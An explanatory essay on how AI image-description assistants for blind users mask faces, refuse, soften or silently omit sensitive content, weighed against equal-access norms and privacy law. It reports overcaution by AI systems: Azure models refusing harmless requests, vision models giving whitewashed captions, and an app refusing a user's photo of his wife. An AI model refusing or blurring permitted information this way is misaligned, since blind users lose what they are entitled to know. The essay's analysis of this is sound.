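# How AI assistants refuse, blur and soften sensitive images when describing them to blind users

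## How an AI image description is made and where content is removed

Blind and low-vision people (called "blind users" here) can ask an AI assistant to describe a photograph in words. The assistant may be a general chatbot or an app built for this purpose, such as Be My AI. That app is part of Be My Eyes, a service that also connects blind people with sighted volunteers.

Most photographs raise no difficulty, but some show a naked body, an injury, a corpse, or the face of someone who never agreed to be described. With these, the assistant may hide the face, decline to answer, or use words so mild that the listener cannot tell what the picture shows. Defenders say such omissions protect the person in the picture, the listener, or a third party. Critics reply that a sighted adult learns all of it by looking. Whether an omission is justified depends partly on where in the system it happens,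 because a blurred face, a blocked upload and a cautious sentence have different causes and leave the listener knowing different things.

### From photograph to speech

*Using Be My AI*, a Be My Eyes help page, describes the process. The user takes a picture in the app or shares one from the phone's photo library or a web page. Be My Eyes sends it to OpenAI, whose model writes a description. The app waits for the complete text, then a screen reader (software that speaks what is on the display, such as VoiceOver on an iPhone) reads it aloud. The user can then ask a question, add another picture, or call a volunteer.

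A vision-language model writes the answer. It converts the image into long lists of numbers, processes them together with text, and produces its answer one piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Part of the text is instructions from the app's developer, which the user does not normally see. These instructions cover the answer's length and tone, what to mention first, and what to leave out.

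*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 blind users of Be My AI through a lab session and ten days of everyday use. The app did not let them attach a question to the first photograph, so they could ask questions only after it had given a general description. Six of the 11 found this a critical limitation. In the everyday part of the study, the median interaction contained 10 words from the user and 160 from the app. With sensitive pictures, taking questions only afterwards also means that the app selects what to mention before users have said why they are asking, and users who hear nothing about a wound have no cue to ask about one.

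### Five points at which content can drop out

Suppose a newspaper prints a photograph of a shirtless man sitting on a kerb outside a damaged building. He has a deep cut across his chest, blood has run down to his belt, and he is looking straight into the camera with his mouth open. A blind reader shares the picture with an assistant.

Some platforms routinely mask images, blurring or covering part of them before the model processes them. The developer De Angeli (2025) reported in *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred* that two OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would comment on a person's posture but not on the expression. When asked directly, they answered that the face was blurry. The same models described the expression when De Angeli used them through OpenAI's own interface. A Microsoft moderator confirmed that Azure blurred faces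 before passing the image on. The same model can therefore describe the same photograph differently depending on which company provides access to it. Be My Eyes blurs faces for its users in Illinois because it fears lawsuits under a state law on biometric data. *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*, published by the company, explains that it blurred faces more widely in 2023.

Next, a separate classifier may inspect the image and block it. Microsoft applies such a filter by default to the chat models on Azure that accept images. The filter checks for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, grades each at one of four levels (safe, low, medium, high), and blocks anything graded medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked request returns an error code to the app, and the developer decides how to handle it. The vision-language model then never receives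 the picture of the wounded man, and the developer writes any message the blind reader hears about it.

Even if an image passes the filters, the model may withhold a description because of its training. Developers tune a model on sample answers and on ratings of its answers, and if the ratings favour caution about blood or bare skin, the model becomes cautious about them. Outsiders can't easily tell this caution from a filter. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) complained that an Azure model kept declining requests as harmless as booking a medical appointment, even though the filters for violence and self-harm were already at their lowest blocking setting. This suggests that the model itself refused, though the requests were text and the complaint mentions only two of the four filter categories.

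There is somewhat better evidence that training produces vague wording. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 internet images of sexual, violent or illegal content and had Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available vision-language model, write a caption for each. The captions typically left out the explicit details. The researchers call such responses "vague or whitewashed" and attribute them to the model's built-in safety measures. A second, more permissive model then restored the details by changing a few words and keeping the rest of the sentence. This does not quite prove that the first model had detected the details it left out, because a different model supplied them.

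The app's instructions to the model can have the same effect as training. On AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple products, a man wrote in September 2023 that he had asked for a closer description of a photograph of his wife in a bikini. The app declined on privacy grounds. His wife, who was sitting next to him, laughed. The refusal may have come from OpenAI's training or from an instruction written by the app's developer, and a user can't find out which. An instruction not to comment on people's bodies would be enough to cause it. The same instruction could remove both the wound and the bare chest from a description of the newspaper photograph.

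Last, a filter may check the finished answer. Microsoft sets the same medium threshold here but grades text by separate definitions, under which graphic depictions of violence and death start at medium. A photograph can therefore pass the input filter even though an accurate description of it is blocked. When that happens, an app that waits for the whole answer usually gets nothing back, while an app that displays text as it arrives gets a description that breaks off. If the filter is down or too slow, the answer goes through unchecked, so the same photograph may get a full description one day and none the next.

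### How a classifier applies a written policy

Many older filters for explicit images detected only nudity or pornography. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LLAVAGUARD*, built a classifier that takes a written policy as input along with each image. The policy has nine categories, including violence, nudity, self-harm and disasters, and each category lists what an image should not contain and what it can. The classifier returns a rating (safe or unsafe), the category that fits best, and a short explanation.

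Three of the categories are relevant to the wounded man. The violence category rules out people planning or engaging in violence but permits educational material about it. The nudity category rules out visible genitals, which the policy defines to include an exposed breast or nipple, but permits educational content about the human body. It also permits artistic nudity if no genitals are visible, a condition that would exclude Michelangelo's *David*. The disasters and emergencies category rules out content about people who have died or been harmed but permits respectful news coverage.

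The classifier probably would not flag the man's bare chest, although the literal wording of the nudity rule could cover it. In one of the sample explanations that Helff and colleagues prepared for training, a picture of shirtless people playing chess in a pool is rated safe. The wound is harder to classify because the photograph is both news coverage and content about a person who has come to harm. The policy doesn't specify which list takes priority, and the classifier sees only the image, without the headline or article.

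On 824 test images, the larger version of LlavaGuard reached a balanced accuracy of 90.8 percent (the average of its success rates on safe and on unsafe images), against 72.9 percent for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's general-purpose model. The comparison flatters LlavaGuard somewhat, because annotators had labelled the images by its own policy. Helff and colleagues also tested whether a classifier follows a change of rules. They took images that the policy rated unsafe, added a statement that the category in question was now permitted, and counted how often the classifier changed its verdict to safe. They call this share the policy exception rate (PER) and combine it with balanced accuracy (Acc) in a single score:

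score = 2 × PER × Acc / (PER + Acc)

LlavaGuard scored 89.9, and ImageGuard, a rival classifier, scored 27.0. These scores imply that LlavaGuard followed the new rule in about 89 percent of cases and ImageGuard in about 17 percent.

Piao and colleagues tried something more demanding than declaring a whole category permitted, which is a fairly crude change. They wrote five policies and had people label the same 62 pairs of images under each. Each pair consisted of an unsafe picture and a nearly identical version with the offending detail edited out. None of the images counted as unsafe under the most permissive policy, while 59 percent did under the strictest, which forbids even an embrace. Classifiers trained on one policy did badly on the others.

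They trained their own classifier first to describe unsafe content, then to judge it under varying policies. On a separate collection of images, it scored 72.2 overall, against 43.6 for QwenGuard, an earlier fixed-policy classifier. It scored 89.0 on sexual images but only 55.2 on self-harm. A photograph of a scarred arm is therefore probably more likely than a nude to be misjudged, even under a carefully written policy.

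Microsoft's filter sorts images into fixed severity levels, and its definitions place some medical and artistic images below the blocking threshold. It rates non-sexual nudity and "wounds, scars and surgical treatment" as safe, nudity in artwork as low, and "graphic injuries and death" as high. The bare chest in the newspaper photograph should therefore pass, but the wound could be rated safe or high, depending on how the classifier interprets the blood. Microsoft suggests that customers consider a custom policy if their medical or educational material is blocked by mistake. Be My Eyes names OpenAI, not Microsoft, as the company that processes its photographs, so these definitions show how a filter of this type sorts images but not what a Be My AI user will encounter.

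### One photograph, five answers

The table gives five invented answers to the blind newspaper reader.

| Form | Meaning | Invented answer | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Blurring or covering part of the image before the model processes it | "A man without a shirt sits on a kerb. A deep cut across his chest is bleeding. His face is blurry." | The wound, but not the expression, and not whether the camera, the newspaper or the assistant's provider blurred the face |
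| Refusal | An answer that declines to describe the image or part of it | "I can't help with this image." | That something set off a rule; it could be pornography or a road accident |
| Softening | Describing sensitive content in words so mild or general that the listener cannot tell what is shown | "A man sits on a kerb. He seems to have been through a difficult experience." | That something is wrong, but not whether he is hurt, ill or grieving |
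| Silent omission | Leaving out something visible without saying that anything was left out | "A man sits on a kerb outside a damaged building, facing the camera." | A calm scene, with no hint that there is more to ask about |
| Disclosed omission | Leaving something out and saying so, with the kind of content named | "A man sits on a kerb outside a damaged building. I have left out the details of an injury to his chest." | That he has an injury and where it is, so that the listener can ask for more or stop there |

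The forms overlap. Masking changes the image, while the other four describe what a listener may hear, so a masked face can reach the listener as a silent omission. This is roughly what happened to De Angeli at first, when the description mentioned posture but not the face.

A failure to see is different from all five. It happens when the photograph doesn't show the information or the model can't work it out, not when a rule or learned caution holds it back. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues recorded many such failures. Users could not get the print on a bottle into the frame. One asked for the measurements of a sofa, which the model could not infer. Another asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad, got "February 2024", and knew that it could not be that old. Where the photograph lacked the information or made it unreadable, sending more pictures solved the problem in 66 percent of cases.

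A description may leave something out because the picture is poor or because a policy removed it, and the wording often doesn't tell the user which. The difference matters because taking another picture cannot restore what a policy removes. A masked face and a badly focused one can both be described as "blurry", and Be My AI usually responds to a poor picture by asking for another. Chrome, Google's web browser, has a feature that describes unlabelled images to screen-reader users. Google wrote in *Using AI to give people who are blind the "full picture"* that the feature gives a simpler answer, or none, when its models may be wrong. In *More accessible web images arrive in 10 new languages*, it added that it checks images and captions for fairness, safety and quality before they are eligible to be shown. Yet according to Google's *Get image descriptions on Chrome*, when the feature cannot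 describe an image, the user hears only "No description available", with no reason given.

### Six test cases

The newspaper photograph involves several concerns at once. Six other situations separate these concerns because they differ in who is in the picture and who chose to look at it.

1. A user photographs their own rash, wound or pregnancy test. Nobody else is in the picture, and the user wants a fact about their own body. Microsoft's definitions rate wounds as safe, so any omission is likelier to come from the model's caution about medical matters or from the app's terms. Be My Eyes tells users not to rely on Be My AI for reading medicine doses or for other safety issues, and asks them not to submit sensitive personal information.

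2. A nude picture that the user did not ask for arrives by message. The user cannot know what it is before getting a description. Detailed images of sexual organs are high on Microsoft's scale, and a filter that blocks the picture without giving a reason leaves the recipient unaware of what somebody has sent them.

3. A news photograph shows the dead. Here the definitions cut finely. Death in a historical, educational or funerary setting is low and passes; a crime or death scene is medium and does not. Mass killing is medium even in a historical or educational setting, so a picture of a state funeral would get through where a picture from a liberated concentration camp might not.

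4. A family photograph has a stranger in it. Nothing in the picture is violent or sexual, and the only question is the stranger's face. Facial description means saying what a face looks like: the expression, the hair, the apparent age. Facial identification means saying whose face it is. Be My Eyes states that Be My AI does the former and not the latter, outside Illinois.

5. An adult seeks a description of an adult image for pleasure. The user knows what kind of picture it is and wants the explicit part, which Microsoft's filter blocks by default at medium or high. The demand is real enough to have come up on AppleVis in September 2023, where one commenter jokingly proposed leaving such pictures to the sighted volunteers and then conceded that they would probably not want to see them either.

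6. An image may show a sexualised minor. Microsoft puts child sexual exploitation at the highest severity. The difficulty lies in the word "may": neither a classifier nor a sighted person can always tell a person's age from a photograph, and a blind user who has received such an image may have no idea of it until an assistant gives some indication of what it contains.

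## The case for equal access: blind adults should be told what sighted people see

Equal access is the principle that a blind person should be able to get the information a sighted person gets from the same image. A sighted reader can see the cut on a wounded man's chest in a newspaper photograph without having to justify looking, and supporters of equal access want a blind reader to be told about the cut on the same terms. In *‘Metadata is wonderful, but there’s a coldness to it’*, Van Hyning and Chundury (2026) studied how the Library of Congress could describe its historical pictures. They took the principle as given, writing that blind users "desire and deserve" access on a par with sighted users.

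### The argument in four steps

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows.

1. The image is already lawfully in front of the user, who took it, received it or found it in a publication.
2. A sighted adult would learn what it shows by looking.
3. A description gives a blind adult that same information and nothing more.
4. So anyone who withholds the description needs a reason that would also justify hiding the image from sighted adults.

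The last step relies on an unstated premise that few people would dispute: blindness is not in itself a reason for an adult to know less about a picture. The argument only limits the reasons for leaving something out, so it doesn't require an assistant to describe everything. The risk of upsetting a blind adult doesn't justify leaving out details of the newspaper photograph, because an editor has already printed it for sighted adults, whom it might upset just as much.

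In most of the test cases, the user can be assumed to possess the image lawfully, but not when it is a sexualised image of a minor. Sighted people can't legally keep such images either, so an assistant that refuses to describe one in detail treats blind people no worse than anyone else. But a sighted person who receives one knows immediately what it is and can report it, so equal access supports telling a blind recipient at least what the image is. The assistant also can't check how the user got a picture. A photograph that someone took secretly through a neighbour's window may look like one the neighbour agreed to, though the neighbour's privacy is a separate argument.

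A sighted adult can see the wound, the bare chest and the open mouth at a glance, but not the cause of a rash or the name of a stranger in a family photograph. The case for equal access is therefore much stronger for describing faces than for identifying them. If the newspaper itself had blurred the man's face, equal access would only require telling the blind reader that it was blurred. The masking that De Angeli found on Azure is different because the cloud provider removed an expression that sighted people could see.

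The claim that a description merely restores information is the weakest of the four. A description can restore too little. Van Hyning and Chundury let blind participants question several sources about each picture, including a person reading out the official catalogue record and a sighted heritage expert describing freely. On a five-point scale of usefulness, the expert averaged 4.8 and the catalogue record 3.58. The catalogue record's median rating meant that it was helpful but gave too little information. Six blind people gave only 35 ratings across all the sources, so the numbers are rough, but they suggest that a correct label, such as "news photograph of an injured man", leaves out much of what a sighted person would see. A description can also add things that a glance would not supply, such as a confident guess about what the man feels. That problem is the main objection to the whole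 view and is discussed below.

Critics can accept the facts and still dispute the argument's final step, that refusing to describe an image treats blind people unequally. A company that refuses to describe a wound in a photograph hasn't hidden the photograph from anyone, and it would also refuse a sighted user who asked for the description. Yet the sighted user knows about the wound afterwards and the blind user doesn't. The case for equal access judges equality by what each person ends up able to know, whereas the defence of a single content policy judges it by whether the company treats everyone alike, which is a respectable standard in many other settings.

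Older services for disabled people have had to decide what a go-between may leave out. Their decisions mostly favour equal access, but none of them settles what an AI company should do.

### Braille *Playboy*

The Library of Congress runs a national programme that reproduces books and magazines in braille and as recordings. From 1973 to 1985 the programme included *Playboy*, one of its most popular magazines. In March 1981 Representative Chalmers Wiley asked the Librarian of Congress, Daniel Boorstin, to drop it. Library staff reviewed the magazine twice that year and both times found that it met their selection criteria.

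Wiley tried again in July 1985 through the budget. He proposed cutting the programme's funds by $103,000, the cost of the braille *Playboy*, from $33,864,000 to $33,761,000. His amendment did not mention any magazine, but in the debate he explained that the public should not think the government approved of "sex-oriented magazines". After the House vote, Boorstin announced that he would end the braille edition. He said he regretted the decision and called the cut a form of censorship.

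The American Council of the Blind and other plaintiffs sued, and a federal judge ruled for them under the First Amendment in *American Council of the Blind v. Boorstin* (Hogan, 1986). Hogan accepted that nobody has a right to a government subsidy, but held that once the government grants one, it cannot withdraw the benefit on a ground that infringes free speech. He classed the braille programme as a "nonpublic forum", a channel for communication that the government opens to a limited group for a limited purpose. Officials may restrict such a forum for any rational reason, provided the reason is not a cover for suppressing a viewpoint.

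Boorstin's lawyers argued that he had wanted to keep the programme out of controversy, which would normally be reason enough. Hogan did not believe them. He found that Boorstin's only reason was Wiley's objection to the magazine's sexual content, which Boorstin had reluctantly adopted. The judge added that Boorstin could have dropped *Playboy* for a neutral reason, for example if it took up unusually many braille pages for its number of subscribers.

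Hogan ordered the Library to resume the braille edition, to produce twelve monthly issues in 1987, and to record the 1986 issues that readers had missed. The plaintiffs had also wanted an order keeping the magazine in the programme unless the Library applied neutral standards. Hogan thought this was unnecessary and trusted the Librarian to follow the ruling.

The case has serious limits as a precedent for AI assistants. The First Amendment restrains the government, and Hogan's reasoning depends on the government's involvement. Congress paid for the programme, and a federal official removed the magazine from it. OpenAI and Be My Eyes are private companies, so the amendment gives a court no basis for asking whether their reasons for refusing an image are neutral. It might even protect their choice of words. Hogan also did not hold that blind readers must have whatever sighted readers have.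 He decided the case on free speech and did not reach the plaintiffs' Fifth Amendment claim.

The case also decided nothing about describing the magazine's famous photographs of naked women. The braille edition never contained pictures. The Library had left them out because they were hard to reproduce in braille, and the lawsuit did not challenge that. When the Library announced that it would start printing again, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that the edition would have articles and columns "but no cartoons or photographs".

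Two of Hogan's points still matter morally outside government. He distinguished between leaving material out because it is expensive and leaving it out because someone disapproves of it. An app that describes a shirt in detail but won't describe a bare chest is probably leaving material out because of disapproval, unlike one that keeps every description short to save money. Hogan also noted that braille is so costly to produce that many blind people depended on the Library's programme for access to information and literature. People who use AI assistants have more alternatives, since they can try a rival app or ask a sighted person, but asking a sighted person about a pregnancy test or a nude picture means giving up their privacy.

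### What audio describers may leave out

Audio description is a spoken account of what a film, play or exhibition shows, usually fitted into the pauses in the dialogue. It deals with images, unlike the braille programme, and its writers have had to decide how to handle sex and violence.

The American Council of the Blind's *Audio Description Standards* (2009), which a committee compiled from existing guidance, prohibits censorship. Describers must not leave anything out because it makes them uncomfortable or offends their politics, and they must convey nudity, sexual acts and violence objectively. A describer who expects to be uncomfortable should turn the job down. The stated reason is equal access: blind people have a right to know the critical visual material that is "evident to sighted people".

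Netflix's *Audio Description Style Guide v2.5* instructs describers not to censor any information and to be "straightforward when addressing nudity, sexual acts, and violence". A11y Canada's *Audio Description Guidelines* extend the rule to swearing and political imagery. The *Recommendation of the Federal Communications Commission Disability Advisory Committee* (2020) lists nudity, sexual acts and violence among the things a script may describe. The committee, which advises the US regulator of broadcasting and telephones, wants blind viewers to have an experience "comparable" to that of sighted ones.

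Equal access doesn't require describing everything. The American Council of the Blind tells describers that they will leave out far more than they include, because nobody can speak as fast as the eye sees. Some speakers at meetings now describe their own appearance for blind listeners, and in July 2026 the organisation resolved that "true visual equity" comes from concise, substantive content and not from an "irrelevant cataloging of personal attributes" (American Council of the Blind, 2026). The professional norm therefore lets describers leave out many details because they are irrelevant, but none because they are distasteful. A describer could skip the colour of the kerb in the newspaper photograph, but skipping the wound would be hard to defend as editing, because it is very likely the reason the paper printed the picture.

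The guidelines also count against softening, even when the describer doesn't deliberately leave anything out. The American Council of the Blind wants describers to state what is visible rather than what they conclude from it. They should mention a clenched fist instead of writing that a man is furious, and when a character seems to die, they might write that his head lolls back and his eyes close. By that standard, "He seems to have been through a difficult experience" is a bad description of the wounded man because it gives the listener a conclusion without the cut and the blood that led to it. Netflix allows the wording to follow the audience and the age rating, so a describer may choose milder words for a children's programme, but nothing comparable supports vague words for an adult reading the news.

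These norms may deserve only limited weight. They come from practitioners, and the American Council of the Blind concedes that its source documents are mostly not the result of scientific research. They were also developed for material made for an audience. A describer at Netflix knows the plot, the rating and the intended viewers, and the actors agreed to appear. An assistant that receives a photograph from a user's phone has none of this information. It often can't tell which details are relevant, particularly when it describes the image before the user asks a question, as Be My AI does.

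The advice to turn the job down also works badly for AI assistants. If a describer declines a film, the producer can hire somebody else and the audience still gets a full description, but a user whose assistant declines to describe a photograph may have nobody else to ask. Be My Eyes comes closest to the professional arrangement because its users can call a sighted volunteer, but they may not want a stranger to see the picture.

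### Telephone relay

The strictest rule against editing by a go-between applies to telephone relay services in the United States. These services let people who are deaf or have a speech disability make calls. In the traditional version, the caller types on a text telephone. An operator, officially called a communications assistant, speaks the typed words to the other party and types back what that party says.

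The federal rule, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), prohibits relay operators from intentionally altering a conversation. They must relay everything verbatim unless the user specifically asks for a summary, and they may not refuse calls or limit how long calls last. The rule makes an exception where the law forbids using the telephone for an illegal purpose, but not for obscenity, cruelty or bad news, so an operator must relay even the news that a caller's parent has died.

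The rule deals with embarrassment by forbidding operators to disclose what they hear or, with a narrow exception, to keep records of it after the call. It also lets users choose a gentler version by asking for a summary. An assistant could copy this fairly closely by describing images plainly unless a user asks for less.

The law behind the relay service matches the principle of equal access. Title IV of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main US disability rights law, requires relay to be "functionally equivalent" to ordinary telephone service, a standard based on what the disabled person can ultimately do. The requirement is still in force. The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), an order issued that August, abolished an obsolete text format for these calls and left the rule on altering conversations unchanged.

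The comparison with telephone relay supports equal access less than it seems to, because the ban on refusing calls rests explicitly on the duties of telephone carriers. Telephone companies connect hearing people without judging what they talk about, and relay extends the same neutrality to deaf people. AI companies have never offered that neutrality to anyone, so a company could say that it gives blind users the same filtered service as everyone else. A defender of equal access would answer that the service should be compared with eyesight, which nobody filters, rather than with a sighted person's use of a chatbot. I think that answer is fair for an app designed solely to replace looking at something, but less convincing for a general chatbot.

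### Whether accessibility law reaches a refusal

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard for accessible websites, require images to have a text alternative that serves the "equivalent purpose". If the newspaper uses the photograph on its own website to show what happened to the man, then "a man sits on a kerb" does not meet that requirement.

However, the duty falls on whoever publishes the image, and an assistant doesn't publish the photographs users show it. Its answer is already text, and a screen reader can read out "I can't help with this image" like any other text. An app could therefore fully meet the standard and still refuse to describe the image.

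The laws that adopt the standard have a similar gap. A 2024 federal rule under Title II of the ADA requires state and local public bodies to make their websites and apps conform to WCAG 2.1 at level AA, the middle of three levels. The Department of Health and Human Services has a parallel rule for organisations that receive its funding. LoPresti (2026), in a compliance vendor's blog post titled *Is your AI chatbot covered by the ADA Title II web rule?*, explains that neither rule sets a target for anyone else. A public library that put an assistant on its website might therefore have duties that OpenAI does not. At its 2026 convention, the National Federation of the Blind (2026), another large membership organisation, protested against a delay to the Title II rule and noted that the health department had also extended its deadlines.

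Title III of the ADA prohibits discrimination by "public accommodations", which roughly means private businesses that serve the public. Courts disagree about whether this includes websites. Reiter and Mazanec (2026), in *Website Accessibility Under the ADA and Local Laws*, report that some courts require a connection to a physical place, and that the California Court of Appeal has held that online-only businesses are not covered. On that reading, Title III does not cover an assistant that exists only as an app.

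If a court did apply Title III, the best argument for a blind user might resemble the one that the National Federation of the Blind's *2024 Resolutions* (2024) make against Walmart. Blind shoppers have long asked store staff to guide them, but some stores began to refuse, which the federation calls a clear violation of Title III. Refusing to describe an image also withholds help that a blind customer needs to use the service. But the same resolution acknowledges that a business need not take steps that would be an undue burden or fundamentally alter its service. A company would probably argue that writing explicit descriptions is such an alteration. It would also point out that it refuses sighted customers too.

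At least 45 countries outside the United States have some government policy on internet accessibility, according to The Irish Times' *Blind internet users struggle with error-prone AI aids* (2024), and such policies can include image descriptions. But requiring a website to supply descriptions is different from requiring an assistant to describe a particular nude or corpse. In the US at least, it is doubtful that disability law covers an assistant's refusal, so the argument for equal access has to be mainly ethical.

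### Does a description create something new?

The best objection to equal access starts from how describing a photograph differs from precedents such as braille and relay calls. Braille replaces printed letters with raised dots, and a relay operator repeats words that someone else chose, but whoever describes a photograph has to decide what to say.

A US appeals court relied on this difference in 2002, in *Motion Picture Association of America, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. Two years earlier, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered large broadcasters to provide 50 hours of described programmes every three months, and the film industry sued. The court contrasted description with captions for deaf viewers, which it called "a precise repetition of the spoken words". Description requires a second script, whose writer has to choose what to mention and how to characterise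 it, and many movements on screen have several possible meanings or a deliberately vague one. The court struck down the rules because they regulated the content of programmes, which Congress had given the FCC no power to do.

The National Federation of the Blind had challenged the same rules on different grounds. It complained that the FCC had never established whether blind people wanted description, rather than having on-screen text read aloud. The court did not need to decide this, but the complaint shows that blind people's organisations have not always agreed on what access requires.

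An AI company could use this objection to defend refusing to describe explicit photographs. A user who asks for a description is asking the company to produce new text, and the company is responsible for what it produces. It may lawfully refuse to write explicit sexual prose for anybody, so it could argue that a user's having a photograph doesn't oblige it to write any.

Supporters of equal access can reply that audio describers also compose new words, yet their profession forbids them to censor. Having to choose the words gives describers latitude over phrasing and emphasis, but it doesn't entitle them to conceal the main thing in the picture. Similarly, American Sign Language interpreters on video relay calls can't translate word for word, but the rules still require them to interpret accurately and impartially.

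The court had decided only that the FCC lacked authority, and Congress supplied that authority in 2010. The FCC reinstated its rules, with some changes, in August 2011 (Browne, 2011, *FCC Adopts Video Description Regulations*). Lawmakers evidently did not think that the creative element in description was a reason to leave blind viewers without it, but they did not dictate its content. The FCC's advisory committee describes its guidance as non-binding and, citing the First Amendment, leaves the final decision to the makers of each programme. US law can therefore require a broadcaster to provide description without requiring the description to mention a naked body.

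The reply seems to me to succeed against the general form of the objection, but it leaves two difficulties.

One difficulty with equal access is that a description can't be checked for completeness as a transcript can. Two honest describers will produce different accounts of a wounded man, so equal access can require a comparable account but not an identical one. The other difficulty is error. Van Hyning and Chundury warn that automated descriptions carry greater risks for blind people, who cannot check them by eye, and their participants noticed an overly "flattering" tone in many of them. An assistant may report a wound where there is only red paint. The risk of such errors is a good reason for the assistant to say how sure it is, but a poor reason to withhold the description, since a wrong answer about a sofa is just as hard for the user to detect and assistants routinely describe sofas.

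The objection is stronger the more a request is for the writing itself. It is strongest when an adult wants an explicit picture described for pleasure, because the company has to supply erotic prose as well as the facts. Describing a pregnancy test takes almost no writing, since the whole answer may be "two lines".

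## The case for protecting the people in the picture

The argument for equal access compares blind viewers with sighted ones. Another view starts with the person in the photograph, who may not have agreed to either of them looking. On this view, that person still has a claim to some control over who learns about their face or body, even when a user needs the information. Somebody photographed the wounded man in the newspaper while he was bleeding on a kerb, and we can't tell from the picture whether he minded.

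Describing a picture to a blind person can wrong the person in it, even if sighted people can already see it and a description would treat viewers equally. When someone posts an intimate picture of a former partner without her consent, each sighted person who opens it adds to the wrong, and so would each blind person who heard a description of it.

The strength of a person's claim to protection depends on the picture. A stranger in the background of a family photograph was standing where anybody could see her. She can hardly object if someone learns that she was smiling, though she might well object if they learned her name. An accident victim may have had no chance to leave or compose himself before being photographed. The dead can't consent, so their families usually have to object for them. People whose intimate images circulate without consent have the strongest claim, because viewing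 the images is itself a harm to them.

### What a description adds to looking

A description of a photograph is text that anyone can search, copy and forward, whereas a sighted person who glances at the photograph keeps only a memory of it. Once software has described every picture in a collection, somebody can type "woman in a hospital gown" and find her in seconds. Descriptions add less risk on a phone that can already search its pictures by content.

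An assistant may also state things about a person that the picture doesn't show. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company's safety report on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, reports that when testers asked an early version to advise a woman in a picture, the model focused on her body weight. It could also often identify the city where a photograph was taken, which could expose someone in hiding.

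Scale makes both problems worse, since a program can process thousands of photographs of strangers. The company also receives a copy of the image. Be My Eyes told users that it had historically saved encrypted image data for quality control, for improving the service and for answering requests from law enforcement.

Many everyday requests don't raise these concerns. If an app tells a blind user that her brother is laughing, and nobody keeps the picture or the text, he is no worse off than if a sighted relative had glanced at him. When users photograph their own face or rash, there is no other person to protect.

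### The 2023 face-blurring episode

Be My Eyes began testing Be My AI in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people. One early tester was Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand. According to a New York Times report reprinted by the Deccan Herald, he found a picture online captioned "woman with blond hair looking happy". The assistant told him she was wearing a dark blue shirt and taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could then ask about her shoes. Later the app stopped describing faces to him, saying it had obscured them for privacy reasons. Mosen was disappointed because he felt he should have the same information as a sighted person.

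By September the test had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. That month the app stopped blurring faces and began blocking any image that contained one, according to Redmond, who works for Vision Ireland, an organisation for blind people. The blocking may have been inconsistent. On 17 September, an AppleVis user reported that after he switched off his Wi-Fi and the app's location setting, the app described two pictures containing people but still blocked others.

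On 18 September Be My Eyes published a statement that sided with its users. The company wanted the app to describe faces without identifying them, and argued that without such descriptions blind people struggle to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. But it called the privacy concerns legitimate, and warned that the app might refuse some images while the two companies looked for a solution. Be My Eyes updated its privacy policy the next morning, and soon afterwards the app was describing faces again. When Redmond asked the chief executive what had happened, he only confirmed that the feature was working and referred to the statement.

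### OpenAI's reasons and biometric law

Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that the model could recognise mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It could identify Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but not his employees. In 2023 it was therefore fairly unlikely to name a stranger in a family photograph, at least compared with a tool built for finding faces, such as Clearview AI. OpenAI still did not want to release a facial recognition tool, and it also worried that the model would make inappropriate statements about people's gender or emotional state.

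The other concern was legal. According to the Deccan Herald version of the report, Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric information, including faceprints. A faceprint is a set of measurements that lets software recognise a face again. A stranger in the background has no practical way to consent through somebody else's phone, so if describing a face involves taking a faceprint, a company could hardly ever do it lawfully in those places.

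It is unclear whether describing a face involves measuring it. A model can report a smile without matching the face to anyone. But GPT-4V could recognise Altman, so a cautious lawyer might not want to argue in court that it takes no measurements of faces. Descriptions returned quickly after a change to the privacy policy, which suggests that the obstacle was partly legal paperwork, though neither company has confirmed this.

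The law also protects people rather haphazardly. Be My Eyes still blurs faces for users in Illinois, wherever the people in the picture live, but it will describe a Chicago resident's face to a user in Ohio.

A week after the statement, OpenAI published its system card. In it, the company reported "many impassioned comments" from testers who wanted to know what people looked like, and promised to let Be My AI describe faces without naming anyone. In OpenAI's own tests, the model refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify a person, and its accuracy on them fell to zero. The tests used public collections of photographs of celebrities and politicians, and pictures of OpenAI's employees to represent private individuals. Redmond wrote that Be My AI had once given him somebody's name without his asking, which these tests would not detect because they covered only requests for a name.

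OpenAI also trained the model to refuse questions about sensitive traits, such as age and race, and requests for "ungrounded inferences", which are conclusions the picture doesn't support. One of its examples is "What job does she have?" In tests the model refused every request for an ungrounded inference. OpenAI called this approach conservative and hoped to relax it for low-risk cases. The rule about age affects descriptions of faces, since apparent age is one of the first things a sighted viewer notices.

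In the same tests, a refusal also had to be concise to count as correct. For ungrounded inferences, the share of correct refusals rose from 7.5 to 50 percent. Short refusals are worse for blind users than for sighted ones, who can look at the picture themselves. The system card left open whether blind people should receive special consideration on any of these questions.

### How the main assistants treat faces now

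The providers' current documents are clearer about naming people than about describing them. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, states that its assistant Claude refuses to name people in images, but sets no limit on describing their faces. The developer Willison (2024) reports that in 2024 Anthropic instructed Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind", but allowed it to discuss a person the user had already named. AWS's *Image understanding limitations* reports that Amazon's Nova models also refuse to name people.

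OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations, none of which concerns people's faces or names. OpenAI's guide for developers doesn't list faces among its limitations either. It does list a block on pictures of CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots) for safety reasons, so one might expect it to list a ban on describing faces too. These omissions don't mean that describing faces is allowed, and the company's general usage policies still apply.

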